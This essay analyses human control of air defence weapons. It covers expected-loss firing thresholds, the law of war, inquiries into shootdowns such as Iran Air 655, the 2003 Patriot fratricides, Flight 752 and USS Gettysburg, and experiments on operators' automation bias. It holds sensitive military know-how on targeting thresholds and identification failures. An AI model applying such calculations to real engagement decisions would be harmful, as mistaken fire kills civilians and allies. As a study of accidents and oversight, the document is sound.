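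A crew that supervises several batteries has the same problem, because the batteries can engage targets faster than the crew can check them. A limit on the number of engagements, which the ICRC also recommends, would help. If a battery had to stop after five shots and wait for new authorisation, its crew would have a reason to look again, though the pause could be fatal during a large raid.

### Weighing a wrong shot against a missed threat

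Because holding fire can kill people too, a rule that considers only wrong shots is incomplete. Decision theory offers a simple way to weigh the two errors. Let p be the probability that a track is hostile, L_w the loss from shooting at a harmless object, and L_m the loss from letting a real threat through. Assume that every shot hits. Firing then causes a loss only if the track is harmless, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L_w. Holding fire causes a loss only if the track is hostile, so its expected loss is p × L_m. Firing has the lower expected loss when

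p > L_w / (L_w + L_m)

Suppose a track is either an airliner with 150 people aboard or an aircraft about to attack a barracks and kill 30 people. The threshold is 150/180, or 0.83. Now suppose the track is a small drone, and that shooting down a harmless one counts as a loss of 1 and missing an armed one as a loss of 10. The threshold falls to 1/11, or 0.09. Only the ratio of the losses matters, so any unit works if it is the same for both.

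By the same calculation, if p = 0.5 in both cases, a crew should hold fire on the possible airliner but shoot at the drone. A single firing threshold for everything in the sky would therefore be a mistake. The order "weapons free", which permits fire at anything not positively identified as friendly, comes close to setting a low threshold for every track, and that is dangerous wherever airliners fly.

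The probability p also depends on how common threats are at the time, so the same software can become much less trustworthy once a raid ends. For software that recommends firing at 95% of real threats and 5% of harmless aircraft, the table shows the probability, calculated with Bayes' rule, that a track is hostile when the software recommends firing at it.

| | During a raid: half of all tracks are hostile | After the raid: one track in 100 is hostile |
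|---|---|---|
| Probability that the track is hostile | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Possible airliner (threshold 0.83) | Fire | Hold |
| Small drone (threshold 0.09) | Fire | Fire |

In this example, an authorisation that covers only small drones is still justified after the raid ends. If it also covers possible airliners, somebody has to notice that it is no longer justified and withdraw it.

Besides firing or holding, the crew can wait while a person checks the track. Suppose the check identifies the track with certainty, but the delay has a probability q of losing the chance to intercept. The expected loss from waiting is then p × q × L_m. At p = 0.9, the expected loss for the possible airliner is 0.1 × 150 = 15 from firing at once and 27q from waiting. Waiting is better unless the delay has more than a 56% chance of losing the interception. For the drone, the expected loss is 0.1 from firing at once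 and 9q from waiting, so waiting is worse if the delay has even a 1.2% chance of letting the drone through.

The best argument for treating possible airliners differently from small drones rests on what the object would be if it turned out to be harmless. A fast track near an air corridor might be a dangerous missile, but it might also be an airliner. That possibility makes a person's approval worth a considerable delay, even if the crew is already 90% sure that the track is hostile. For small drones, approval is worth almost no delay, and advance authorisation makes sense.

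### Why the law asks for more than a sum

The law of war does not allow a crew to fire simply because firing lowers the expected loss. It also applies to defensive fire, because Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, counts defensive violence against an enemy as an attack.

The principle of distinction permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives, and the crew has to satisfy that requirement before it weighs anything. The ICRC maintains that deciding what counts as a military objective requires judgements of context and value that "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". The Protocol presumes, in cases of doubt, that objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes are civilian. Under the drone threshold of 0.09, a crew would fire at an object that was 90% likely to be harmless, which is hard to reconcile with the presumption if the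 object is a quadcopter of a kind sold in shops.

The law also weighs harms under the rule of proportionality, but only to limit attacks that are otherwise lawful. The rule forbids an attack on a military target if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. It does not permit a crew to shoot at a probable airliner to save a larger number of people on the ground. The duty to take precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, whereas the calculation justifies a check only when its expected benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

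Many ethicists object that the two losses differ in kind. A crew that shoots down an airliner kills its passengers, whereas a crew that lets a missile through fails to prevent killings by someone else. On a widely held view, killing is worse than failing to save, and a person's claim not to be killed does not disappear when killing them would save more people. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a similar view in 2006, when it struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The case concerned peacetime and passengers known to be innocent, so it does not settle what a crew may do in war when it can't identify a track.

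Someone who defends the sum can account for some of this by giving wrongful killing more weight. If each death on the airliner counts ten times, L_w becomes 1,500 and the threshold rises to 0.98. The sum can't include an absolute prohibition on wrongful killing, because no finite number represents it. A crew that followed such a prohibition would never fire while any doubt remained.

Yet crews do fire while doubt remains, and the commanders who write hostile criteria accept some rate of error whether or not they calculate it. The expected-loss calculation is most useful to these commanders, who can use it to check whether their draft rules treat airliners and drones consistently. It is a poor reason for an individual shot, because the crew rarely knows p and a low expected loss does not make a civilian object a lawful target.

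### Is air defence a precedent for other weapons?

Armed forces have used automatic air defences for decades, and most governments accept them. Some people conclude that other autonomous weapons should be acceptable too, provided that a person authorises them properly. Work argues along these lines from eight decades of American weapons, including homing torpedoes and naval mines as well as air defences. He proposes seven principles, which in brief are:

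1. A responsible human chain of command guides and oversees every use.
2. Only people decide to begin a sequence of actions that may kill.
3. People cannot transfer their responsibility to machines.
4. Whoever authorises or operates the weapon has sufficient information about its performance, the target and the surroundings, including any civilians.
5. Once a person has begun the sequence, the weapon may finish it without further oversight, within authorised limits that include place and time.
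6. Human judgement is sufficient if the engagement follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. Keeping a person in or on the loop is optional.
7. Commanders act on evidence that a weapon is misbehaving, and investigate unintended attacks on noncombatants.

These principles describe advance authorisation, extended from air defence to weapons in general. They require limits but don't say how wide the limits may be, which is what most of the disagreement is about. Work's own history includes a weapon that failed on this point. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System was a small munition that could fly as far as 70 miles, search 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers, and attack anything that matched its library of approved targets. If it flew a shorter distance, it had fuel to search a larger area. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it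 because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search area or duration grew. Work presents this as proof of American caution, and it may be. It is also evidence that a good record in a small, well-watched space does not carry over to a large one.

ARI does not cite Work, but it answers the same argument by distinguishing two kinds of software. Aegis and Patriot follow explicit rules that engineers wrote, so a given input leads to a given output, and investigators can trace afterwards why the system fired. Modern machine-learning models are trained on examples, and nobody can reliably predict how they will behave on inputs unlike those examples. ARI cites Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing imagery. Its image-recognition models were trained mostly on data from Afghanistan and were of little use for following refugees in Ukraine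 until the developers added satellite images of that country. A weapon with the same weakness could misidentify a target with high confidence, without its software flagging the error or its operator noticing it.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats "autonomous weapons" as one technology with an eighty-year safety record. It is less convincing as a defence of the old software, since explaining an accident afterwards does not help the people who were on the aircraft. The distinction between rule-based software and trained models may also stop matching the one between air defence and other weapons. According to Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025), the US Army plans to list what operators do at each air defence terminal and then write AI algorithms to process the information behind those decisions. If the algorithms are trained models,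 the record of rule-based air defence will be weak evidence about the safety of even new air defences.

Air defence weapons and weapons that hunt on the ground also face different targets. A missile diving at a ship is recognisable as a threat by its behaviour, and it comes to the weapon. A weapon that hunts on the ground has to pick out its target from among things that are attacking nobody. In September 2026, Amir reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone had chosen and bombed a target within a map drawn by a person. The map resembles the limits on an air defence battery, but not everything inside it is necessarily hostile. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon meant to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, which could easily attack similar trucks carrying civilians to safety.

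The ICRC, which counts air defences in automatic mode as autonomous weapons, wants a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), its appeal to governments before a review conference that November, proposes banning weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military by nature, with limits on the area, duration, number of engagements and situations of use. People would also have to be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off in time, as far as this is feasible. The conference did not open treaty negotiations, as Løvold reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

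A ship's gun at sea, set to automatic mode for a few minutes against incoming missiles, would fit these restrictions well. But the ICRC counts weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to be unpredictable, which could rule out a model that only distinguishes missiles from aircraft, even if years of tests had shown it to be reliable. The ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Read literally, that would forbid automatic fire by a battery defending a city's residents.

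## What went wrong when air defences hit the wrong aircraft?

In January 2020, an Iranian missile unit on alert near Tehran shot down an airliner that had just left the city's main airport. This is one of a few such accidents that investigators have described in enough detail to show where the engagement went wrong. In some of them, the equipment misidentified an aircraft and the crew believed it, but in the best documented, the crew did not use the correct information on their displays. A crew that trusted its computers more might therefore have spared Iran Air 655 in 1988, but would still have shot down a British Tornado in 2003.

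### Iran Air 655: a climbing airliner reported as a diving fighter

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force shared with airlines. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at it. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The ship's Aegis system had recorded radar data and many of the crew's button presses, so Fogarty's team could compare what the consoles displayed with what the operators remembered.

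The recordings show that the aircraft climbed steadily from take-off to 13,500 feet, where the missiles hit it, and that its transponder replied only in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use. The crew, however, believed that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, descending towards the ship and replying in Mode II, a military mode.

Aegis had not identified the aircraft's type for the crew. When he endorsed the inquiry, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that the Navy had never advertised the system as able to do this. The aircraft's first label came from a standing rule under which ships marked every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy".

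The Mode II reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. An identification supervisor selected the airliner's track as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His device picked up transponder replies from a set distance, which he had to adjust by hand. He did not adjust it as the airliner flew towards the ship, a mistake that the console's design made more likely, so the device kept picking up replies from Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. He saw a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s and announced an F-14.

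The altitude error is harder to explain. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before Captain Will Rogers decided to fire, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have displayed a climb. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the petty officer was so convinced of an attack that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have read out the range, which was falling, and listeners might have mistaken it for the altitude. Rogers's air-warfare adviser passed the report on without checking the altitude on his own console. The large screen Rogers was watching could not display live altitude.

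Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and most of his attention was on the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, which threw books and loose equipment around the control room. He had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but he held off because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the supposed fighter.

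Several other people might have stopped the shot. One officer told Rogers that the track was possibly a commercial aircraft, and Rogers acknowledged this. The regional task force's headquarters agreed to the engagement on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first, but had no time to check the ship's report. A crew member aboard the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, thought the track was a pilgrimage flight, and an officer there judged it no threat. The officer directing the frigate's weapons did not recall hearing about a pilgrimage flight. The airliner never answered the radio warnings. Fogarty found such warnings ambiguous because they did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for, and he thought the pilot was probably not monitoring the emergency frequency during the climb.

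Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's computer alone. The Department of Defense's reviewers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, since the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was closing on the ship and was not answering, and Rogers could treat it as hostile until proven otherwise. Crist's view seems more likely, because Rogers had already held fire once for lack of evidence. But if Crowe was right, better altitude data would not have saved the airliner. The main fault would then be the rule that let Rogers presume the aircraft hostile, since his crew was too busy to notice evidence that it was an airliner.

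The recommendations covered equipment and people. Crowe wanted the large screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and to separate vital information from the rest. He also wanted a senior officer to confirm any report that changed the tactical picture just as the captain was about to fire. The inquiry recommended relieving the air-warfare adviser of his second job as a radio talker. Crist ordered the rule about tracks from Iran corrected.

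The inquiry found no culpable conduct aboard the ship, and Crowe placed the principal responsibility on Iran. These judgements came from one side in a fight, assessing its own officers, so they deserve less weight than the recordings, which contradicted the Pentagon's first account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had at first told the public that the plane was diving and outside its air corridor. Without the recordings, the crew's version might have been accepted. One crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft passed through 33 seconds after the missiles hit it.

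### The Patriot shootdowns: a missile symbol on a friendly aircraft

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery was watching for ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on its screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The software compared each track with criteria drawn from the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and these were so broad that a Tornado descending towards its airfield met them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

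A valid reply to the battery's encrypted IFF query would have prevented the engagement. The Tornado sent none, probably because its IFF had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. As a result, the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the wider air picture that might have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft.

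The crew had about a minute to decide. Their decision to fire followed their rules of engagement and their training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew could not have known this, and waiting would have been dangerous if the aircraft had been a missile.

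Battalion headquarters might have stopped the shot if it had been properly linked to the battery. Planners could have prevented the situation by routing returning aircraft away from the Patriots. The board's published recommendations include closer coordination over airspace and research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail. The commander who reviewed them added an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. As a British body, the board could do little about the Patriot's software except send its report to the American investigators and ask liaison officers to follow up.

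Eleven days later a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. This time the software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the battery's launchers were on standby when the supposed missile appeared, and that a superior ordered the crew to bring them to ready. The system was in automatic mode, so by his account it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, without anyone ordering the shot. Someone could have prevented it by leaving the launchers on standby or switching out of automatic mode, but they would have had to remember within seconds that the system could fire on its own once the launchers were ready.

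The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the US defence secretary, examined both accidents. It also considered a third, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that it had mistaken for an enemy one. The board named three shortfalls:

- The encrypted IFF performed very poorly. Exercises had already revealed this, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
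- Patriot, the Aegis ships and the airborne radar aircraft did not share and match their tracks well, which could leave a battery "very much alone".
- Patriot's operating methods, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks rather than this war. They were largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust them.

The last of these mattered because real threats were rare, as they are once a raid has ended. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine true ones, and nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. At one sortie in 1,000, it would have raised about 41 false alarms, and four in five alarms would have been wrong. Patriot actually engaged two friendly aircraft in addition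 to the nine missiles, so about 18% of its targets were friendly.

The same record is also evidence for automation. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. The board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It recommended keeping the weapon but giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

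### Who was at the Patriot console?

The general then in charge of the US Army's air defence school asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, to study the human side of the Patriot accidents. The general was worried that operators had not been vigilant and had trusted the automation uncritically. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, Hawley traces these failings to decisions others had made long before the war.

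Hawley calls one of these "undisciplined automation". Engineers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, and nobody worked out whether a person could do it well. Operators had to watch for long periods while nothing happened, then spot within seconds the rare case that the software had got wrong. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but neither the software nor the training dealt with the weakness adequately.

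The other was how the Army trained and staffed its crews. Training consisted largely of drills, in which soldiers learned to carry out set procedures quickly. This prepared them well for a raid that looked like the drill but poorly for judging whether a missile symbol was plausible, which requires knowing how the software classifies tracks and where it tends to fail. The Army also staffed consoles with fairly junior people and moved them to other jobs before they could become experts. Hawley argues that operators need more skill when a system is automated, because the system handles the easy decisions and leaves them the hard ones.

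His account complicates the Defense Science Board's call for more operator control, because the operators of the battery that killed the Tornado's crew already controlled the decision to fire. Another button or another ten seconds would have achieved little unless they also had a reason to doubt the symbol and another source to check it against. Bode and Watts reach a similar conclusion from a wider set of accidents. They argue that automation has left air defence operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles", and that better training is necessary but will not solve the problem. Hawley has more confidence in expertise. We cannot tell from the 2003 cases which of them is right, since neither crew had the kind of training Hawley recommends.

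### Ukraine International Airlines 752: a radar pointing the wrong way

On 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq, a short-range Tor missile unit near Tehran shot down a Boeing 737 bound for Kyiv. All 176 people on board died. In its final report of March 2021, Iran's Civil Aviation Organization blamed the crew's failure to realign the unit's radar with north after moving their vehicle some hours earlier.

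The error was more than 100 degrees. The airliner was south-east of the unit, but the display showed it west-south-west, so a plane climbing away from the airport seemed to be approaching the capital. The operator took it for an incoming target. According to the Iranian report, he tried to pass the details to his command centre, but the message did not get through. The rules required him to hold fire unless ordered to shoot, but he fired less than a minute after detecting the aircraft, and fired a second missile about 30 seconds later.

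The sensor had detected a real aircraft and measured most of its motion correctly, because rotating a radar picture changes an object's bearing and heading but not its range, speed or rate of climb. The operator could therefore have noticed that the target was climbing at an airliner's speed. Checking the timetable might not have helped, since the flight had left about an hour late.

The command centre could have refused permission if the message had reached it. The Iranian authorities could also have closed the airspace, but they left it open to airliners on a night when they expected American retaliation. A Canadian forensic team reported in June 2021 that it had found no evidence of a premeditated attack. It thought the operator had probably acted on his own, but held Iran's senior officials responsible for the conditions that made this possible. Iran controlled the missile unit, its records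 and its crew, so nobody outside the country has been able to check the account of the misaligned radar as Fogarty's team checked the Vincennes crew's account. The Iranian report's recommendations were mostly about managing civil flights near military activity.

### USS Gettysburg: silence from a faulty IFF

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed one jet just after its crew ejected. The other missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet. The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi movement, which had attacked the carrier's group that night.

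The ship had poor information about friendly aircraft. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation, describes several simultaneous faults. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagement. The radar aircraft overhead was also having radar trouble. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had dropped out repeatedly, and the ship's IFF worked only intermittently. The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF had failed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that they believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and that somebody had tagged the two jets as "unknown".

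Because the crew did not know about the IFF fault, the lack of a reply seemed to be stronger evidence of a threat than it was. Suppose a working interrogator gets a reply from 95% of friendly aircraft and from no missiles. A missile is then 20 times as likely as a friendly aircraft to give no reply (100% against 5%), so the lack of a reply is strong evidence of a threat. A broken interrogator gets no reply from either, so the lack of a reply does not help tell them apart. A crew that does not know whether the interrogator is working may wrongly multiply its estimate of the odds of a threat by 20.

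The captain could have held fire, and others soon had warning signs. A pilot radioed "Stop shooting at us." A military lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a missile. Air Force Times reports that a battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

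Investigators found the captain's decision neither "reasonable" nor "prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). This verdict is much harsher than the one on Rogers, and the standard was different. Fogarty asked whether Rogers had acted prudently on what his crew told him. The Gettysburg investigators judged the decision against all the information available to the captain and his ability to learn of the faults and compensate for them. Rogers would probably have fared badly by that standard too, because a nearby console showed the correct altitude.

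The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the accident to too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" (subordinates speaking up when they see a mistake) on the cruiser. The ship had spent only seven of the 45 days before the accident with the group whose air defence it was supposed to run. The summary mentions no faulty equipment, but a Navy officer told The War Zone and other outlets that the IFF problem affected Aegis software across the fleet. Another said that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the accident on correcting Aegis faults.

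### Where the error entered

| Case | What the sensors had | What the software concluded | What the crew believed | Time to decide | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | A climbing aircraft replying in Mode III only | Nothing about aircraft type | A descending F-14 | About 3 min 40 s from the captain's first warning | The captain, his adviser or the task force |
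| Tornado, 2003 | A descending aircraft with no IFF reply | Anti-radiation missile | The same | About 1 min | The crew, or headquarters with a better link |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A friendly aircraft | Ballistic missile | The same | Seconds once the launchers were ready | Whoever ordered or carried out the change to "ready" |
| Flight 752, 2020 | A climbing aircraft, shown in the wrong direction | No published finding | An incoming target | Less than 1 min | The operator, or a command centre he could not reach |
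| Gettysburg, 2024 | Friendly jets, with IFF and data link unreliable | Did not establish that they were friendly | Cruise missiles | Not in the Navy's summary | The captain or his watch team |

The Patriot cases were failures of classification. The operators had seen nothing to contradict the missile symbol, so paying closer attention to their screens would not have helped. They needed narrower classification criteria in the software, a second source of identification, or enough knowledge of the system to suspect a false alarm. On the Vincennes, the correct data had already reached the ship, so an independent radar would only have given a busy crew another correct altitude reading that they could overlook. The crew needed a display that put the data in front of the captain and a habit of checking spoken reports against it.

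Flight 752 and the Gettysburg do not fit neatly under either heading. In both cases, faulty equipment or a faulty set-up corrupted some of the evidence, and the people who fired missed signs that something was wrong. A warning that the radar was misaligned or the IFF was down might have prevented either accident without any change to the classification software. The warning would have to reach the person deciding whether to fire, since some people on the Gettysburg had known about the IFF faults for weeks.

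Classifying these accidents by the operator's place in the loop explains little. A person chose to fire at Iran Air 655, the Tornado, Flight 752 and the Super Hornets. Only the F/A-18 was shot down by a weapon that, according to Scharre, completed the engagement by itself, and even then an order had set it off.

### The shootdowns of 2026

Two more recent cases can't yet go in the table. One is the loss of the three American F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, because it is still uncertain which weapon hit them. Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, gives only US Central Command's attribution to Kuwaiti air defences, a term that can include fighters as well as missile batteries. The most specific claim is still the early suspicion that a Kuwaiti fighter shot them down, but that is not a finding. The remedy depends on who fired. If it was a Patriot battery, the obvious questions are the ones from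 2003 about classification criteria and IFF codes. If it was a pilot, the questions are what the pilot could see, what a controller had said and whether the jets had exchanged IFF signals.

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 crashed into the sea near the Strait of Hormuz. *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Central Command's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", and that people familiar with the incident believe the other aircraft was also an F-16. Both aircraft were defending ships and US forces against Iranian missiles and drones. The pilot ejected and survived, and the full investigation is still open. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that two days after the crash the Pentagon announced it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect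 targeting".

American forces use AI in the war with Iran, but there is no public evidence that AI misidentified the aircraft in either case. Broad criteria, a dead transponder or a misheard number were enough to cause the earlier accidents, and similar problems remain plausible explanations for these two.

### The refusals that nobody investigates

All these inquiries began because somebody fired and hit the wrong aircraft. When an operator doubts that a symbol marked as a missile is correct, waits, and finds that it is a friendly jet, there is usually no report. The day before the Vincennes fired, another American warship, USS Halsey, warned away an Iranian F-14 that it considered a possible threat. The papers of the Department of Defense's inquiry mention this in one sentence, and only because of the shootdown the next day.

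This makes the accident record a poor guide to how often people catch a machine's mistakes. If Patriot software had wrongly recommended firing at 100 friendly aircraft in 2003, for example, and crews had refused 98 times, two aircraft would have been lost. The same number would have been lost if the software had made only two wrong recommendations and crews had accepted both. The inquiries could have read much the same, even though human approval would have prevented 98% of the wrong shots in the first case and none in the second.

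A mistaken decision to hold fire is recorded only when it does harm. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the ship never fired at it. Fogarty listed the attack among the reasons Rogers fired a year later. Crews and commanders therefore learn from disasters caused by firing and by holding fire, but hear little about the far more numerous occasions when holding fire was right.

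The inquiries can establish that a particular failure is possible and how it happened, but not how common it is or whether operators make air defence safer overall. Answering those questions requires counting the wrong recommendations that people rejected as well as those they accepted. Experimenters can do this because they know in advance which recommendations are wrong.

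## Why do operators accept a machine's judgement when it is wrong?

In published experiments, the rate at which people deferred to unreliable advice ranged from under a tenth of cases to about two thirds. This variation seems to come largely from differences in how sure people were of their own answers. The question has become more urgent as armed forces use AI to identify targets. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough for control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

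### Four ways to miss a machine's mistake

Suppose software labels a friendly jet as a missile, and the operator does not correct the label. At least four explanations are possible, and time pressure and workload affect each one differently.

One reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. For example, an operator has a jet's flight plan on another screen but still accepts the machine's label. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong directions, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. Comparing sources takes time and attention, so a short deadline or a heavy workload should make automation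 bias worse. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues) starts from this hypothesis in an experiment on planning missile strikes. CSET warns that these conditions can also reduce the bias, perhaps because a person with no time to read a recommendation acts on a first impression.

A *complacent* operator never looks at the flight plan, because the software has been right so often that checking seems pointless. CSET gives the example of Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who grew so comfortable while testing the company's Autopilot in 2016 that he missed motorway exits while dealing with emails and calls. A busy operator gains the most from not checking. More reliable software can make the problem worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate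 than when its accuracy varied.

*Loss of vigilance* is the fading of an operator's attention during a long, quiet watch, whether or not the operator trusts the machine. It is caused by too little work, as on the Patriot watches that Hawley described. When an alarm sounds, the operator is suddenly under time pressure.

*Loss of skill* develops over months or years, until the operator looks at the right evidence but can no longer judge it. CSET notes that automation has made flying safer but has also given airline pilots fewer chances to take control in difficult situations, which may leave them less able to do so when they need to. An operator who is out of practice might still reach the right answer with enough time, but a deadline takes that time away.

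An hour-long experiment can measure automation bias but not what happens over a whole watch or career, so the evidence on those longer-term effects comes mostly from accidents and other professions.

### What people do with bad advice

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain asked 64 undergraduates to choose which in-flight cruise missile to redirect to a newly discovered target. Each student worked from a printed table, once with a computer's ranking of three options and once without. Half of the students had an intelligence report that the computer's algorithm could not take into account, which made its first choice wrong.

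The ranking made the students decide much faster. It accounted for about 37% of the variation in decision times after excluding variation explained by other effects (partial eta squared = 0.374). It made no significant difference to accuracy overall (p = 0.222), but students with a wrong ranking made more mistakes than students with a right one (p = 0.024).

This is weaker evidence of automation bias than it first appears. The students with the wrong ranking also had a harder problem, because they had to account for the extra report, and some might have failed without any ranking. The statistical test was also meant for paired answers from the same people, but each student did only one trial with a ranking. Cummings and Guerlain said their test did not establish cause and effect, but they left recommendations out of the next version of the interface as a precaution. They also cite an experiment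 on wing icing, in which pilots with a decision aid did better than pilots without one when its advice was right, and worse when it was wrong.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger effect. Participants saw eight images for about two thirds of a second each, marked with enemy or civilian symbols, and then had to recall which symbol had appeared with one of the images. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases in a laboratory experiment with 135 participants and 67.3% in an online one with 423. Across all the cases where the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online.

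Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. Some of it was reasonable, because the participants were unsure of their own memories (their average confidence was about 55 out of 100) and never learned which answers had been right. But the robot had told them it could be wrong. They also had no time limit, so people who doubt their own judgement may defer to a machine even without a deadline. More time would help an air defence operator only if the operator could do something useful with it.

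In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), seventeen volunteers wearing virtual-reality headsets watched the ground from a simulated drone. They had 2.5 seconds to classify each object as a target or not, while a coloured marker showed an AI's judgement. When the AI was right, they scored 87.1% with a fast AI and 90.3% with a slower one. Their scores fell to 50.2% and 61.1% respectively when it was wrong.

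The delay may have let people form their own view before they saw the AI's. The fast AI was also less accurate, so the experiment does not separate timing from accuracy. But people who noticed the difference in accuracy should have trusted the fast AI less, so timing is the more likely explanation.

Baker and colleagues also combined the volunteers' answers to simulate teams. Teams of eight reached 100% accuracy when the slower AI gave wrong advice, but only 74% when the fast AI did, which the researchers attribute to people making the same mistakes together. The way the simulation weighted the answers must explain much of the 100% figure, because eight independent people who are each right 61% of the time would reach only about 73% by majority vote. Still, a second operator adds less protection if both operators are reacting to the same marker.

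### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports the experiment closest to an air defence crew's task, and by far the largest. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. Some then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer, while others received none. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

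People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. People also switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds hid more of the aircraft, so the difference can't be attributed to time pressure alone.

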